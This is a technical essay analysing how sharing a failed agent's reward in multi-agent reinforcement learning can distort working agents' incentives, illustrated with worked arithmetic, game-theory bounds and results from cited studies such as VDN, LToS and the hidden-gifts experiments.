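When a working agent's training objective includes a failed agent's reward, the best policy under that objective may be one that no designer wanted, even if the agent learns perfectly. Researchers have seen trained helpers neglect their own tasks or keep helping for too long, and trained teams give up total reward to favour one member. The other problems below follow from the arithmetic of the changed sum, but no experiment with failed agents appears to have tested them. The worked examples are illustrations and ignore discounting.

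### A skewed exchange rate

Suppose four agents each put a weight of 1 on their own reward, and the three working agents also put a weight of 1 on the failed agent's. If each agent learned separately, a working agent would give up at most 1 of its own reward to earn the failed agent 1. But if a method such as VDN trains the team on the sum of the relational rewards, the failed agent's column weight is 4. The team will then give up almost 4 of any other agent's reward for 1 of the failed agent's. It will prefer a plan that earns the failed agent 3 to one that earns a working agent 10, because 4 × 3 is more than 10, even though the unweighted total will be 7 lower.

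Under the same rule, the failed agent's column weight grows with team size, reaching 20 in a team of 20. A designer who wants the failed agent's reward to count $c$ times as much as anyone else's should therefore divide the extra weight among the other $N-1$ agents, so that each puts $(c-1)/(N-1)$ on the failed agent. For $c = 1.5$, that is about 0.17 in a team of four and 0.026 in a team of 20.

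How much extra weight is safe depends on the alternatives. Suppose the plan with the highest unweighted total beats another plan by $m$, and the failed agent would earn $d$ more under the other plan. The first plan remains the better one as long as

$$c - 1 < \frac{m}{d}$$

In the example, $m$ is 7 and $d$ is 3, so the column weight can rise to about 3.3 before the team changes plans.

Findik and colleagues saw such a loss when they favoured one crossing order for three robots in a narrow passage and the team's total fell by about 1. But all three robots were working, and the grid-world results after the breakdown show no sign of such bad trades. A designer might also want an uneven exchange rate, for instance if the failed robot is carrying something valuable, but the rate should then depend on that value rather than on the number of teammates.

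### Neglecting one's own task

An agent that learns separately can also make bad trades if its self-weight is low. With a self-weight of 0.1 and a weight of 0.9 on the failed agent, earning 10 from its own task adds only 1 to the agent's relational reward. Earning 2 for the failed agent adds 1.8, so the agent abandons its task. With a self-weight of zero, it will give up any amount of its own reward to increase the failed agent's reward even slightly.

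The condition for helping has the same form as Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, which *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) uses to support a similar model of altruism. According to the rule, an animal will help a relative if the relative's gain, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. Relatedness is never more than 1, so the gain must be larger than the loss, but reward weights can exceed 1 unless the designer limits them.

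The clearest evidence of self-neglect comes from Haeri and colleagues' fast agents with self-weights of zero. The effect of a low but nonzero self-weight is a prediction.

Keeping the self-weight at least as high as the weight on the failed agent rules out trades that lower the pair's total, but it doesn't protect a helper whose sacrifice raises the total. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents in games where someone has to do costly work for the group, such as pulling a lever so that the others can leave a room. The most productive set-ups often left one agent with almost nothing. When the researchers gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated returns across episodes and discounted the gains of agents that had been ahead, the agents took turns at the costly role. These agents were all healthy, but a robot that always does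 the rescuing could fall behind in the same way. If that robot's own task matters, the designer may need to set a minimum for its reward as well as a limit on the weights.

### Help that continues for too long

Agents can keep helping after their help stops being useful, as Haeri and colleagues' helpers without self-weights did when they hovered around the slow agent at its landmark. This can also happen if someone repairs the failed agent but leaves its weight high. Suppose the stuck robot in the grid world can move again but still has a column weight of 4. The team will leave the last resource to the repaired robot even if a teammate could get there four steps sooner, by the same arithmetic that made a slow rescue worthwhile.

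No experiment has tested what happens when a failed robot is repaired but its raised weight remains. Haeri and colleagues never changed the weights during a run, and the stuck robot in Findik and colleagues' experiment never recovered. The closest evidence is their test with two healthy agents and one resource, where the total was lower when the more distant agent had the extra weight. A repaired robot with a raised weight would likewise be a healthy agent with extra weight.

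Restoring the old matrix once a detector reports the repair would not immediately stop the team from helping, because the weights affect behaviour only through training. The team would still have to unlearn the habit, and if training has ended, changing the matrix does nothing. It might be better to train the team with both failures and repairs, raise the weight only while the agent is broken, and let every agent observe whether it is broken. The policies could then learn when to help and when to stop.

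### Less effort from the agent being helped

An agent that is only slowed can still work, but sharing rewards may reduce its incentive to do so. Suppose an effort would earn it a reward of 10 and a penalty of 4, and it has to give 70% of the reward to its teammates. It would keep 3 and lose 4, so it does better by not making the effort. Without sharing, it would gain 6 overall.

This only happens if the agent bears the whole penalty for trying, for example because the designer subtracts energy use separately. If the penalty is part of the reward that the agent divides, the agent keeps 30% of 10 − 4, or 1.8, so trying is still worthwhile. Yi and colleagues' corridor task works this way, because each agent's reward includes the penalty for its moves.

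Copying rewards instead of dividing them lets the slowed agent keep its full gain, but that agent may still wait for help. Suppose a helper could do the slowed agent's work but would lose 6 in reward by doing so. The helper puts a weight of 1 on both agents' rewards, while the slowed agent counts only its own. If the slowed agent does nothing, helping raises the helper's relational reward by 10 − 6 = 4, so the helper does the work. The slowed agent then gets 10 by waiting, compared with 6 by working, and the pair's total falls from 6 to 4.

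The economist James Buchanan described this problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, an essay from 1975. Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, sets out Buchanan's version with the outcomes ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The giver's ranking comes first in each pair:

| Giver | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Doesn't help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

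The giver prefers to help no matter what the recipient does, and a recipient who can count on help prefers to work less, so they end up with payoffs of 3 and 4, respectively. In a second version, which Buchanan called passive, the giver would rather not help someone who is working. This version has two stable outcomes, in which the recipient either works without help or works less and gets help. The two-robot example is of this kind, so the outcome may depend on what the robots learn first. If the slowed robot rarely succeeds early in training, the helper may learn to do the slowed robot's work before the slowed robot does.

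The usual remedy is to help only recipients who make an effort. According to an article in ProMarket, Buchanan thought this took "strategic courage" because the giver has to put up with the recipient's suffering until the recipient changes. Dughera and Marciano (2023), in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, conclude that more altruistic givers are less likely to withhold help. A larger weight similarly discourages a helper from withholding help. In the robot example, a helper with a weight of $w$ on the slowed agent loses $10w - 6$ each time it withholds help from an idle teammate, which is 4 at $w = 1$ and 14 at $w = 2$. An independent learner also doesn't take into account that its refusals might teach a teammate to work. The designer would therefore have to make the help conditional, for instance by raising the weight only while the slowed agent is trying to move.

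Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's effort. In Sescon's example, a farming household that works four hours a day cuts this to two if it gets more food than it needs, but works eight if it has unused land and gets a tractor and training. Similarly, carrying a slowed robot all the way to its goal would make its own movement unnecessary, while pushing it within reach would make its last few moves worthwhile.

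The experiments with weak agents did not compare how hard those agents tried with and without help.

### Corrupted rewards

A malfunction may also damage whatever measures the failed agent's reward. Without reward sharing, the resulting errors would affect only that agent's own learning, but sharing adds them to every objective that includes its reward, multiplied by that reward's weight.

Suppose the grid-world team has one resource left and the stuck robot has a column weight of 4. Each step of delay should lower the team reward by 3 for the working robots and 4 for the stuck one. If a faulty sensor records +1 per step for the stuck robot instead of −1, the team reward rises by 1 with every step, because −3 + 4 = 1. The best plan is then to leave the resource alone until just before the time limit. With equal weights, the same fault would make each step worth −3 + 1 = −2, and the team would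 still do best to finish quickly.

Some reward errors don't misdirect the working agents. If the number of steps is fixed and the sensor always adds the same amount, all plans gain equally and the best one doesn't change. Errors matter when the team's behaviour affects how large or frequent they are.

The designer could lower the failed agent's weight, as Findik and colleagues did for the walking robot's failed leg. The designer could also ignore the reward the failed agent reports and estimate its true reward from what it does. In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, each agent learned to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applied the same model to its teammates' observations and actions. In two of the three games, the best of these agents did as well as agents that received their teammates' true rewards. In the third, where agents had to leave enough apples for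 the supply to regrow, agents that received true rewards earned the highest total.

Estimating a teammate's reward this way would protect a team from a faulty reward signal, but not necessarily from a faulty sensor, because the estimates use the teammate's observations. The model must also have learned from similar situations. If two agents are rewarded for different things, the model estimates what the observer would have earned in its teammate's place, which could be a serious error if the working robot delivers parcels and the broken one inspects pipes.

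### Penalties that make quitting attractive

Many tasks subtract a little reward at every step so that agents finish quickly. A working agent that receives the failed agent's reward also receives these penalties, and it can avoid them by ending the episode.

Suppose two robots are searching a building when one gets stuck. Each loses 1 per step, and the working robot can end the episode for both of them at once by leaving. Freeing the stuck robot would take $T$ steps and earn the stuck robot 20. If the working robot has a self-weight of 1 and a weight of $w$ on the other's reward, leaving is worth 0 and the rescue is worth

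$$-T + w(20 - T)$$

A rescue that takes 12 steps is worthwhile only if $w$ is above 1.5. If the working robot counted the stuck robot's gain of 20 but not its penalties, a weight above 0.6 would be enough. If the rescue takes 20 steps or more, no positive weight makes it worthwhile. Beyond 20 steps, a higher weight makes leaving look even better, although the designer may have raised the weight to encourage a rescue.

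This happens because leaving cancels the stuck robot's future penalties, as if it were no longer stuck. The designer can correct this by applying the stuck robot's penalties for all remaining steps when its teammate leaves. With 50 steps remaining, leaving then gives a return of $-50w$, and the 12-step rescue gives a higher return than leaving once $w$ exceeds about 0.21.

The grid world gives no evidence either way, because a team there can't end an episode early by giving up.

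### Counting every agent equally

A designer could try to avoid these problems by giving every agent a weight of 1 on every reward. All the agents would then maximise the team's total, so their interests would no longer conflict. The exchange rate would be one to one, and the designer would not have to lower any weights after a repair. The slowed robot in the earlier example would also do its own work, because it would count the 6 the helper would lose as well as the 4 it could save by waiting. Any weight above 2/3 on the helper's reward would be enough for this. However, corrupted rewards would still reach every agent, and quitting could still give the highest total, depending on the penalties.

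A common objective also doesn't guarantee a good result. Agents can get stuck in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Suppose four robots equally split the cost of a charging station that takes 100 a day to run, although another would cost only 1. A self-interested robot would switch, cutting its own cost from 25 to 1. A robot that counts everyone's costs equally would stay, because the other three would still pay the full 100 and its switch would raise the total to 101. The total would fall to 1 only if all four switched.

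This example adapts one from Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*. They study congestion games, in which players choose resources such as roads and the cost of each resource depends on how many players use it. In their model, a player with altruism $\alpha$ minimises $1-\alpha$ times its own cost plus $\alpha$ times the total cost. Since the total includes the player's own cost, this equals

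$$C_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} C_j$$

An altruism of $\alpha$ therefore means that an agent gives its own reward a weight of 1 and every other agent's reward a weight of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, all the weights are equal.

The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. For atomic congestion games, in which each player is large enough to affect the others noticeably, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism*, derived a bound for costs that rise linearly with the number of users:

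$$\frac{5+4\alpha}{2+\alpha}$$

The worst equilibrium can have 2.5 times the minimum cost when players are selfish and 3 times the minimum when they are fully altruistic. Chen and colleagues showed that some games reach these bounds exactly. They also proved that the best equilibrium has at most $2/(1+\alpha)$ times the minimum cost, so at least one equilibrium is optimal under full altruism ($\alpha = 1$). Altruism can improve the best equilibrium and worsen the worst because an altruist has more reasons to stay put, since a move that would help the altruist may hurt someone else.

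One of their examples shows how this happens. At $\alpha = 1$, it amounts to three robots that can each take a short route through two corridors or a long route through three. Each robot's delay in a corridor is twice the number of robots inside if the corridor is narrow, and equal to that number if it is wide. If all three take their short routes, they don't meet, and their delays add up to 9. If all three take their long routes, each robot shares two narrow corridors and has a wide one to itself, for a delay of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 per robot and 27 in total. If one robot then switches to its short route, its own delay falls to 8 but another's rises by 1. A selfish robot would switch, but a fully altruistic one has no reason to, since the total stays at 27.

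Learners could still escape this equilibrium by chance. If one robot switched while exploring, the others would gain by following, and the total would fall to 21 and then to 9. The equilibrium is harder to leave if the delay in the narrow corridors is 1.9 times the number of robots instead of twice. The first switch then raises the total from 25.8 to 25.9, although the robot that switches still saves 0.9. A team that stays in the equilibrium has a total delay almost three times the minimum of 8.7.

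Altruism doesn't have this effect in every game. The table gives upper bounds on the price of anarchy from Chen and colleagues, for players who are all equally altruistic:

| Type of game | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic congestion, linear costs | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Four players splitting the cost of facilities | 4 | 8 | No limit |
| Players choosing facilities that benefit the group | 2 | 2 | 2 |
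| Each player choosing one resource from the same set, linear costs | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Very many tiny players, linear costs | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |

The figures for players choosing one resource apply only if nobody chooses at random. If players do, the ratio can come arbitrarily close to 2 at any level of altruism. A small robot team resembles the atomic games more than it resembles traffic with countless tiny players, but whether altruism hurts the team also depends on the task.

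After a breakdown, perhaps only some agents will count the others' rewards. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) shows that, in the worst case, a mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers causes more congestion than selfish drivers alone. The possible harm is greatest when half of the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the share approaches zero or one. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) points out that a mixture can also reduce congestion. In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik found that atomic games with altruists often have no equilibrium in fixed choices, although they always have one if delays rise linearly.

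These results show what can happen, but not what learning agents usually do. They also assume that agents change policies one at a time, so they apply most directly to agents that learn separately. Most of Findik and colleagues' equal-weight VDN teams failed to recover, but the experiment doesn't show whether they had reached an equilibrium or were still learning badly.

Fully shared rewards have also done worse than partly shared ones when all the agents were healthy. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) varied how much agents worked for themselves, for their own group and for everyone. In two of the set-ups without full common interest, average rewards were significantly higher than with full common interest. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) started agents with fully shared rewards in Cleanup, a game in which someone has to clean a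 river so that apples will grow. Agents that could adjust their own weights reached an average reward of 320, compared with 264 for agents whose weights stayed fixed. Such gaps could come from poor equilibria or from the difficulty of learning from a reward that mixes the effects of everyone's actions.

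## How shared rewards hide what an agent's own actions achieved

An agent may be unable to learn the right behaviour from the combined reward, even when that reward favours it. The agent receives one number that depends on luck and its teammates' actions as well as its own, so credit assignment, which means working out what its own actions contributed, is difficult. Adding a failed agent's reward can make credit assignment easier or harder, depending on whether the working agent can affect that reward.

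### Noise from rewards an agent can't affect

Suppose agent $i$'s training reward includes neighbour $j$'s reward, but nothing agent $i$ does can change it. The extra term then has the same average whichever action agent $i$ takes, so on average it doesn't affect the comparison between actions. In a policy-gradient method, its expected contribution to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_{ij}\,r_j\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a)\big]=w_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[r_j]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_i(a)\big]=0$$

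where $\pi_i(a)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a$. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1.

The extra term still varies from one try to the next, and this variation makes the effect of agent $i$'s own actions harder to detect. If every agent's reward has the same variance $\sigma^2$, the rewards vary independently and agent $i$ has a self-weight of 1, the variance of its combined reward is

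$$\sigma^2\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}^2\Big)$$

Adding the rewards of ten such neighbours at weight 1 makes the variance eleven times as large. For example, if one action earns 1 more than another on average and $\sigma$ is 1, an agent using only its own reward must try each action about 8 times before the expected difference is twice its standard error. With the ten neighbours' rewards added, it must try each action about 88 times.

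The formula squares the weights, so small ones do little harm. Ten neighbours at weight 0.1 increase the variance by only 10%. A single neighbour at weight 3, on the other hand, makes the variance ten times as large, almost as much as ten neighbours at weight 1. A failed agent that nobody can help is the plainest case, because a designer who raises its weight gets all of this noise and no useful signal in return. (If the failed agent's reward is constant, it adds no noise. The problem arises when the reward fluctuates, perhaps because of a faulty sensor.)

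Noise that affects all the agents together is worse. If the eleven rewards rise and fall together by the same amount, the variance of their sum is 121 times that of one reward. Something similar could happen in the grid world, where one slow robot can prolong the penalties for nearly all the others. A critic that can predict a neighbour's reward can remove the predictable part from the comparison, but an independent learner often observes too little to do this.

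When working agents can help a failed agent, a higher weight on its reward also makes the effect of helping easier to detect. In a VDN team of four with independent rewards that each have variance $\sigma^2$, the team reward has a variance of $4\sigma^2$ with equal weights and $(1+1+1+16)\sigma^2=19\sigma^2$ with a column weight of 4 on the failed agent. The number of tries needed to detect an action's effect is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect. A working agent therefore needs 4.75 times as many tries to detect how an action affects its own task. But helping has four times as large an effect on the team reward, so detecting it takes only about 0.3 times as many tries. This may be one reason why extra weight made rescue plans easier to learn in Findik and colleagues' experiments. If the failed agent is beyond help, the extra weight only makes it harder for working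 agents to detect how their actions affect their own tasks.

### A limit on unearned rewards

Some learning methods can go wrong even without random noise, because they reinforce whatever an agent was doing when a reward arrived. In *Rationality of Reward Sharing in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Miyazaki and Kobayashi derived their bound on indirect reward to prevent this in profit sharing, one such method.

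When a reward arrives, a profit-sharing agent gives less credit to the rules (situation-action pairs) it used earlier in the episode. Arai, Sycara and Payne explain in *Experience-based Reinforcement Learning to Acquire Effective Behavior in a Multi-agent Domain* that an agent going round in a loop uses the same rules repeatedly, so those rules can collect more credit than the ones that lead out of the loop. They call a policy rational if it is guaranteed to reach a goal instead of looping forever. Indirect reward increases the danger of giving a loop too much credit because an agent can receive it while looping.

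The bound is easiest to read when the longest episodes are the same length, $W$, for agents that earn a reward directly and for those that receive it indirectly. It then simplifies to

$$\mu<\frac{1}{\left(1+M+M^2+\dots+M^{W-1}\right)(n-1)\,L}$$

Here $\mu$ is again the indirect reward as a fraction of the direct reward, and $n$ is the number of agents in the team. At most $M$ rules compete in one situation, and at most $L$ of them are rational.

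A small example gives the same result, though it is a reconstruction and not the published proof. Suppose two rules compete in each situation, only one of them is useful, and credit halves with each step back from the reward. An agent that earns 100 after three steps gives its rules credits of 100, 50 and 25. Its only teammate spends those three steps pushing against a wall, using the same useless rule each time. That rule collects $\mu(100+50+25)=175\mu$, which is less than the weakest useful rule's credit of 25 only if $\mu$ is less than 1/7. In a team of four, each agent can receive indirect rewards from three others, so the useless rule could collect three times as much and the limit falls to 1/21.

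The limit becomes very small as teams or episodes grow. The table gives it for $M=2$ and $L=1$:

| Longest episode | 2 agents | 4 agents | 11 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 1/7 | 1/21 | 1/70 |
| 5 steps | 1/31 | 1/93 | 1/310 |
| 10 steps | 1/1,023 | 1/3,069 | 1/10,230 |

If four agents each had five actions, as in the grid world, and episodes lasted ten steps, the bound would be about one in seven million. A designer who followed it would share almost no reward.

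The limit is this strict because it rules out the worst case. Matsui and Ohwada (2008), in *Rationality of Profit Sharing Based on Expected Value*, note that the original rationality proof for profit sharing also analyses the worst case, and that the resulting condition makes the method less effective. They analyse the average case instead. Arai and colleagues remove loops from an agent's memory before assigning credit, which would stop the useless rule in the example from receiving credit three times. But their agents received only their own rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much more reward a team could share this way.

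A Q-learning agent, to which the bound doesn't apply, may also overestimate the value of pushing against a wall at first if it receives reward while doing so. But it can correct the estimate once it finds that other actions are followed by just as much reward, so the main effect is that it needs extra tries.

### Why a few teammates can be better than many

Sharing rewards can also help agents discover useful actions that earn them nothing directly. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) studies both this benefit and the difficulty of assigning credit. The agents learn independently, but each receives the average of all its team members' rewards.

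The paper starts with a simple environment with two locations. An agent on its own gets no immediate reward for visiting the first, but the visit makes a reward available at the second. In a team, a teammate may be collecting a reward at the second location at the same moment, and the agent gets a share of it. If each teammate is independently able to collect a reward half the time, the chance that at least one does so is 50% in a team of two, 87.5% in a team of four and 99.9% in a team of eleven. The first theorem proves that in some environments this chance rises with team size.

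A large team collects rewards almost all the time, so an agent receives a share even when it is doing nothing useful. The second theorem states that the information in the team reward falls to zero as the team grows. Its proof relies on the average reward varying less in larger teams. This variation is a weak measure of difficulty, because multiplying every reward by the number of agents would restore it without making learning easier.

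Dividing a team's total reward by the number of agents doesn't make it easier for an agent to detect what its own action achieved. In a team of $n$ agents with equally noisy, independent rewards, averaging shrinks the effect of an agent's action on its own reward to $1/n$ of its original size, but it shrinks the standard deviation of the noise only to $1/\sqrt n$. The agent therefore needs $n$ times as many tries to detect the effect as it would from its own reward alone, just as it would if the team added the rewards.

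Radke and colleagues found that small teams performed best in several environments. In an extended version of the two-location task, a single agent achieved 25.2% of the best possible reward and a team of two achieved 66.5%. Adding more agents brought diminishing returns. Agents in larger teams learned similar values for all their actions. They made the preparatory visit too often and collected rewards too rarely.

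In Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, teams of two and four did best, with half the agents cleaning and half picking apples. With six agents, three became cleaners, but two of them tended to clean the same stretch of river. In Neural MMO, a large simulated world where agents had to gather both food and water, teams of two to four also did best. A single agent didn't learn to gather either well enough to earn any reward.

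These scores are averages per team member. In Cleanup, a larger team shares the same river and orchard, so some of the decline may come from crowding rather than poor credit assignment. The duplicated cleaning suggests that poor learning also contributed. Difficulty assigning credit could also help explain why some mixtures of individual, group and common rewards did better than common rewards alone in the credo experiments by Radke and colleagues.

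In a team with a failed agent, a preparatory visit earns nothing until another robot finishes the rescue. Sharing the failed agent's reward can make that visit worth learning. But if agents learn separately, it may be better to give the extra weight to a few agents that can reach the failed one than to the whole team, since one potential helper was apparently enough in Haeri and colleagues' cyclic pattern.

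### When the reward depends on what a teammate does next

An action can be essential to a shared reward and still be hard to learn, because the reward arrives only if a teammate later does its part. Malenfant and Richards built a small task to study this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025). Two agents in a grid world each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both agents get a larger reward if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the agent that goes first has to drop the key after using it so the other can pick it up.

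Each agent sees only the nine cells around it. When the second agent finds the key, it can't tell whether the first agent dropped it or nobody had picked it up yet, so the researchers call the drop a hidden gift. Agents aren't penalized for keeping the key, and dropping it brings a reward only if the other agent has learned to find it and open a door. For instance, if the other agent does this 5% of the time, 19 out of 20 drops bring no reward.

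Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine methods, running each ten times. The methods included VDN, QMIX and others that combine agents' values, as well as centralised critics and independent learners. With every method, the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. VDN and QMIX agents stopped dropping the key and lost most of the reward for opening their own doors. Agents trained with MAPPO, which uses a centralised critic, learned to open their own doors but then usually kept the key.

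The researchers then gave several of the methods more information. Telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key didn't solve the problem. Telling it which action it had just taken helped independent policy-gradient agents, which then opened both doors much more often than random agents did. All the agents' networks had some memory, so this input let them connect a later reward with having dropped the key. The methods designed for teams still failed with the same information.

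Even the successful agents' results varied widely between runs. Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the policy update that accounts for how the shared reward depends on the other agent's policy. A version that used only the agent's own policy reduced the variation most. Over 26,000 episodes, all the policy-gradient versions reached fairly high success rates, so the correction mainly made learning more reliable.

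The task had only two agents, and the researchers note that communication or a better memory might make it easier. A rescue can also be easier to see than a dropped key. If the second robot can see that the stuck robot is now next to a resource, it can respond to that position without knowing which robot pushed it there. The first robot still has to learn that its push contributed to a later reward. Raising the failed robot's weight makes that reward larger, but doesn't identify which of the first robot's earlier actions mattered.

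A teammate's exploration can also make the best joint action look bad. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested this with the Climb Game, an established test in which two agents choose actions at the same time and receive the same reward:

| Agent 2's action | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
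|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome, a reward of 11, comes when both agents choose A. But if agent 2 still acts at random, A earns agent 1 an average of −6.3, while C earns 3.7. Agent 1 therefore learns to avoid A before agent 2 can learn to choose it. Methods in which one learner chose both actions consistently found the reward of 11. An actor–critic method with a separate actor for each agent often reached only 7, even though it had a centralised critic, and VDN got no more than 6. A rescue that needs two robots could fail in the same way if a robot loses a lot of reward by trying to help alone.

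### When one helper would be enough

In their main experiment, Bhustali and colleagues used a system of four components that gradually wear out. Each component has its own agent, which can do nothing, inspect the component or repair it. All the agents share the costs of inspections, repairs and the risk that the whole system fails. The researchers varied how many components must work for the system to run, from all four to only one. The systems were small enough that the researchers could compute a nearly optimal central plan for comparison.

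The decentralised methods cost on average only 0.3% more than the central plan when all four components had to work, and 10.3% more when one was enough. These averages use the best of each method's ten training runs, so a typical run may have done worse. In the system that needed only one component, VDN's best team cost 15.4% more than the central plan, QMIX's 12.5% more, and the best actor–critic team 6.3% more. All of them did much better than the best simple maintenance rule, which cost 39% more than the central plan.

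Spare components make coordination harder because the value of one repair depends on what the other agents do. Bhustali and colleagues show this in a game with two failed components, where repairing either one is enough to avoid a system failure. Suppose a repair costs 10 and a system failure costs 100. VDN has to represent the team's reward as one number for agent 1's action plus another for agent 2's. If it fits all four combinations equally well, it gets these values:

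| Repairs | Actual reward | VDN's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | −100 | −75 |
| One component | −10 | −35 |
| Both components | −20 | 5 |

Each agent's repair adds 40 to the estimate whatever the other agent does, so both agents repair and the team pays 20 instead of 10. If the system needs both components, the best fit also adds 40 for each repair, but then repairing both is correct. QMIX combines the values more flexibly, but it provably can't represent the best choice in the redundant system either.

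The proof for VDN assumes a single decision and weights all four combinations equally. Agents that have mostly stopped exploring would try some combinations more often and might learn different values. In the longer maintenance task, excess repairs were only one of several problems. Some teams inspected at the wrong times, and others accepted too much risk. One method gave every agent full information about the components and still cost 6.8% more than the central plan, so limited information can't be the only cause.

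In this study, components failed rather than agents, and the agents already shared all the costs. The study is still relevant to a team with an immobilised robot that any of several teammates could rescue. If VDN learns that each teammate should help regardless of what the others do, several may leave their own tasks for a rescue that needs only one. Raising the weight on the failed robot's reward could make this worse. In the example, doubling the cost of a system failure to 200 raises the estimated benefit of each repair from 40 to 90, although the second repair is still useless.

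The rescue in Findik and colleagues' grid world was different because it needed two robots, each pushing in a different direction. An additive team value fits that requirement better, at least in a single decision like the one in the proof, so their success with weighted VDN may not carry over to failures where one helper is enough.

### Agents that stop contributing

When credit is hard to assign, one agent can end up doing the work while another does little. Sunehag and colleagues called this the lazy agent problem when they introduced VDN. One agent learns a useful policy first, and a second agent's early attempts to contribute then get in its way. Those attempts lower the team reward, so the second agent learns to stay idle.

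For example, a team might earn 10 when one robot works and the other stays out of the way. If the second robot tries to help, the team earns 14 when it succeeds and 8 when it fails. At a success rate of 20%, trying earns the team an average of 9.2, so the robot learns to do nothing. With more practice, it might succeed more than a third of the time, which would make trying worthwhile, but it gets little practice once it has stopped trying.

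A lazy agent in this sense would increase its own training reward by contributing but hasn't learned how, whereas the slowed robot in the previous section did less because waiting for help earned it more. Giving the slowed robot a smaller share of a teammate's reward might restore its effort, but the lazy agent needs better information or more practice.

The hidden-gifts experiment is a particularly severe example. With several methods, agents sometimes gave the gift by dropping the key early in training, but then stopped. Malenfant and Richards suggest that shared value updates let noise from unrewarded agents overwhelm the useful signal, which could explain why these teams also lost the rewards for their own doors. If a similar collapse followed a breakdown, adding the failed agent's reward could make the team stop doing some of the work it had already learned.

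Doing nothing is sometimes the right policy for an agent. In Bhustali and colleagues' system that needed only one working component, the nearly optimal plan maintained two components and let the other two, which were more expensive to repair, wear out. The agents responsible for those two were right to be idle. One way to test whether an idle agent could do more is to train only that agent for a while, keeping its teammates' policies fixed. If the team's unweighted reward rises, the agent had something useful to learn. If it doesn't, the agent may already be doing the right thing, or it may be able to contribute more only if its teammates change too.

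## Learning the weights, and adding rewards without changing the best policy

Fixed weights can misdirect working agents and make it harder for them to learn what their own actions achieve. Two kinds of method might limit these problems. One lets agents learn the weights or adjust them as conditions change. The other adds rewards that make a good policy easier to find without changing which policy is best. Only one of the studies below appears to have tested its method with a malfunctioning agent, so most of what follows about sudden failures is inferred from how the methods work.

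### Learning how much reward to share

In the corridor task described earlier, two agents learned what fraction of their rewards to give each other. Yi and colleagues call the method LToS, for "learning to share". Every agent has two policies, and each time step works as follows:

1. The agent's high-level policy chooses what fraction of its reward to keep and what fraction to give each neighbour.
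2. Its low-level policy chooses an action, taking into account the fractions its neighbours are offering.
3. The environment gives each agent its own reward, and the agents divide these rewards as chosen.

Training adjusts each agent's low-level policy to increase the agent's reward after sharing, and its high-level policy to increase the team's total reward. Sharing doesn't change the total, because the fractions of its reward that each agent distributes sum to 1, so the high-level policies can raise the total only by changing how agents act.

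To find the best fractions exactly, Yi and colleagues would have to train the low-level policies fully for every possible set of fractions. Instead, they update the two levels in turn and leave out a computationally demanding term that describes how changing the fractions would change what the low-level policies learn. They also let each agent choose its fractions independently, using only what it can observe. Their proof shows that the high-level policies have the right objective, but not that these policies will find the best fractions.

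In the corridor, LToS did about as well as a single network controlling both agents. Yi and colleagues also tested it in two larger tasks. In the jungle task, 20 agents share 12 sources of food. An agent gets a reward of 1 for eating and 2 for attacking another agent, and the victim loses 4. In the traffic task, each agent controls the lights at one intersection and loses reward for every waiting vehicle. The table gives the average reward per step in the jungle and the average number of red lights a vehicle waits for at each intersection.

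| Method | Jungle (higher is better) | Traffic, 36-intersection grid (lower is better) | Traffic, part of Shenzhen (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent deep Q-networks | 0.24 | 0.90 | 13.99 |
| QMIX | 0.04 | 5.94 | 19.74 |
| Same low-level learner, no sharing | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
| Fixed fractions | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| LToS | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

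Sharing fixed fractions of reward did little better than no sharing, and did slightly worse on the traffic grid. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning the fractions and changing them during an episode. In the traffic task, most agents gave away more of their reward during the two rush hours, especially the busier one.

This suggests that LToS could also respond to a breakdown, at least if breakdowns happened during training. It might also share the failed agent's reward better than a fixed rule. In the earlier example, a working robot loses 7 by pushing and the stuck robot gains 13, so a helper that keeps all its own reward needs more than 54% of the stuck robot's to benefit from pushing. An equal split among three helpers gives each only 33%, but a learned split could give 60% to the one robot in position to push.

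However, each agent decides who receives its own reward, so the working robots can't count the stuck robot's reward more unless it gives them a larger share. If the stuck robot's high-level policy learned only in a healthy team, the robot may keep most of its reward. If the breakdown also disables its computer, it can't choose new fractions. A designer could avoid this by letting a central program choose the fractions for a failed robot.

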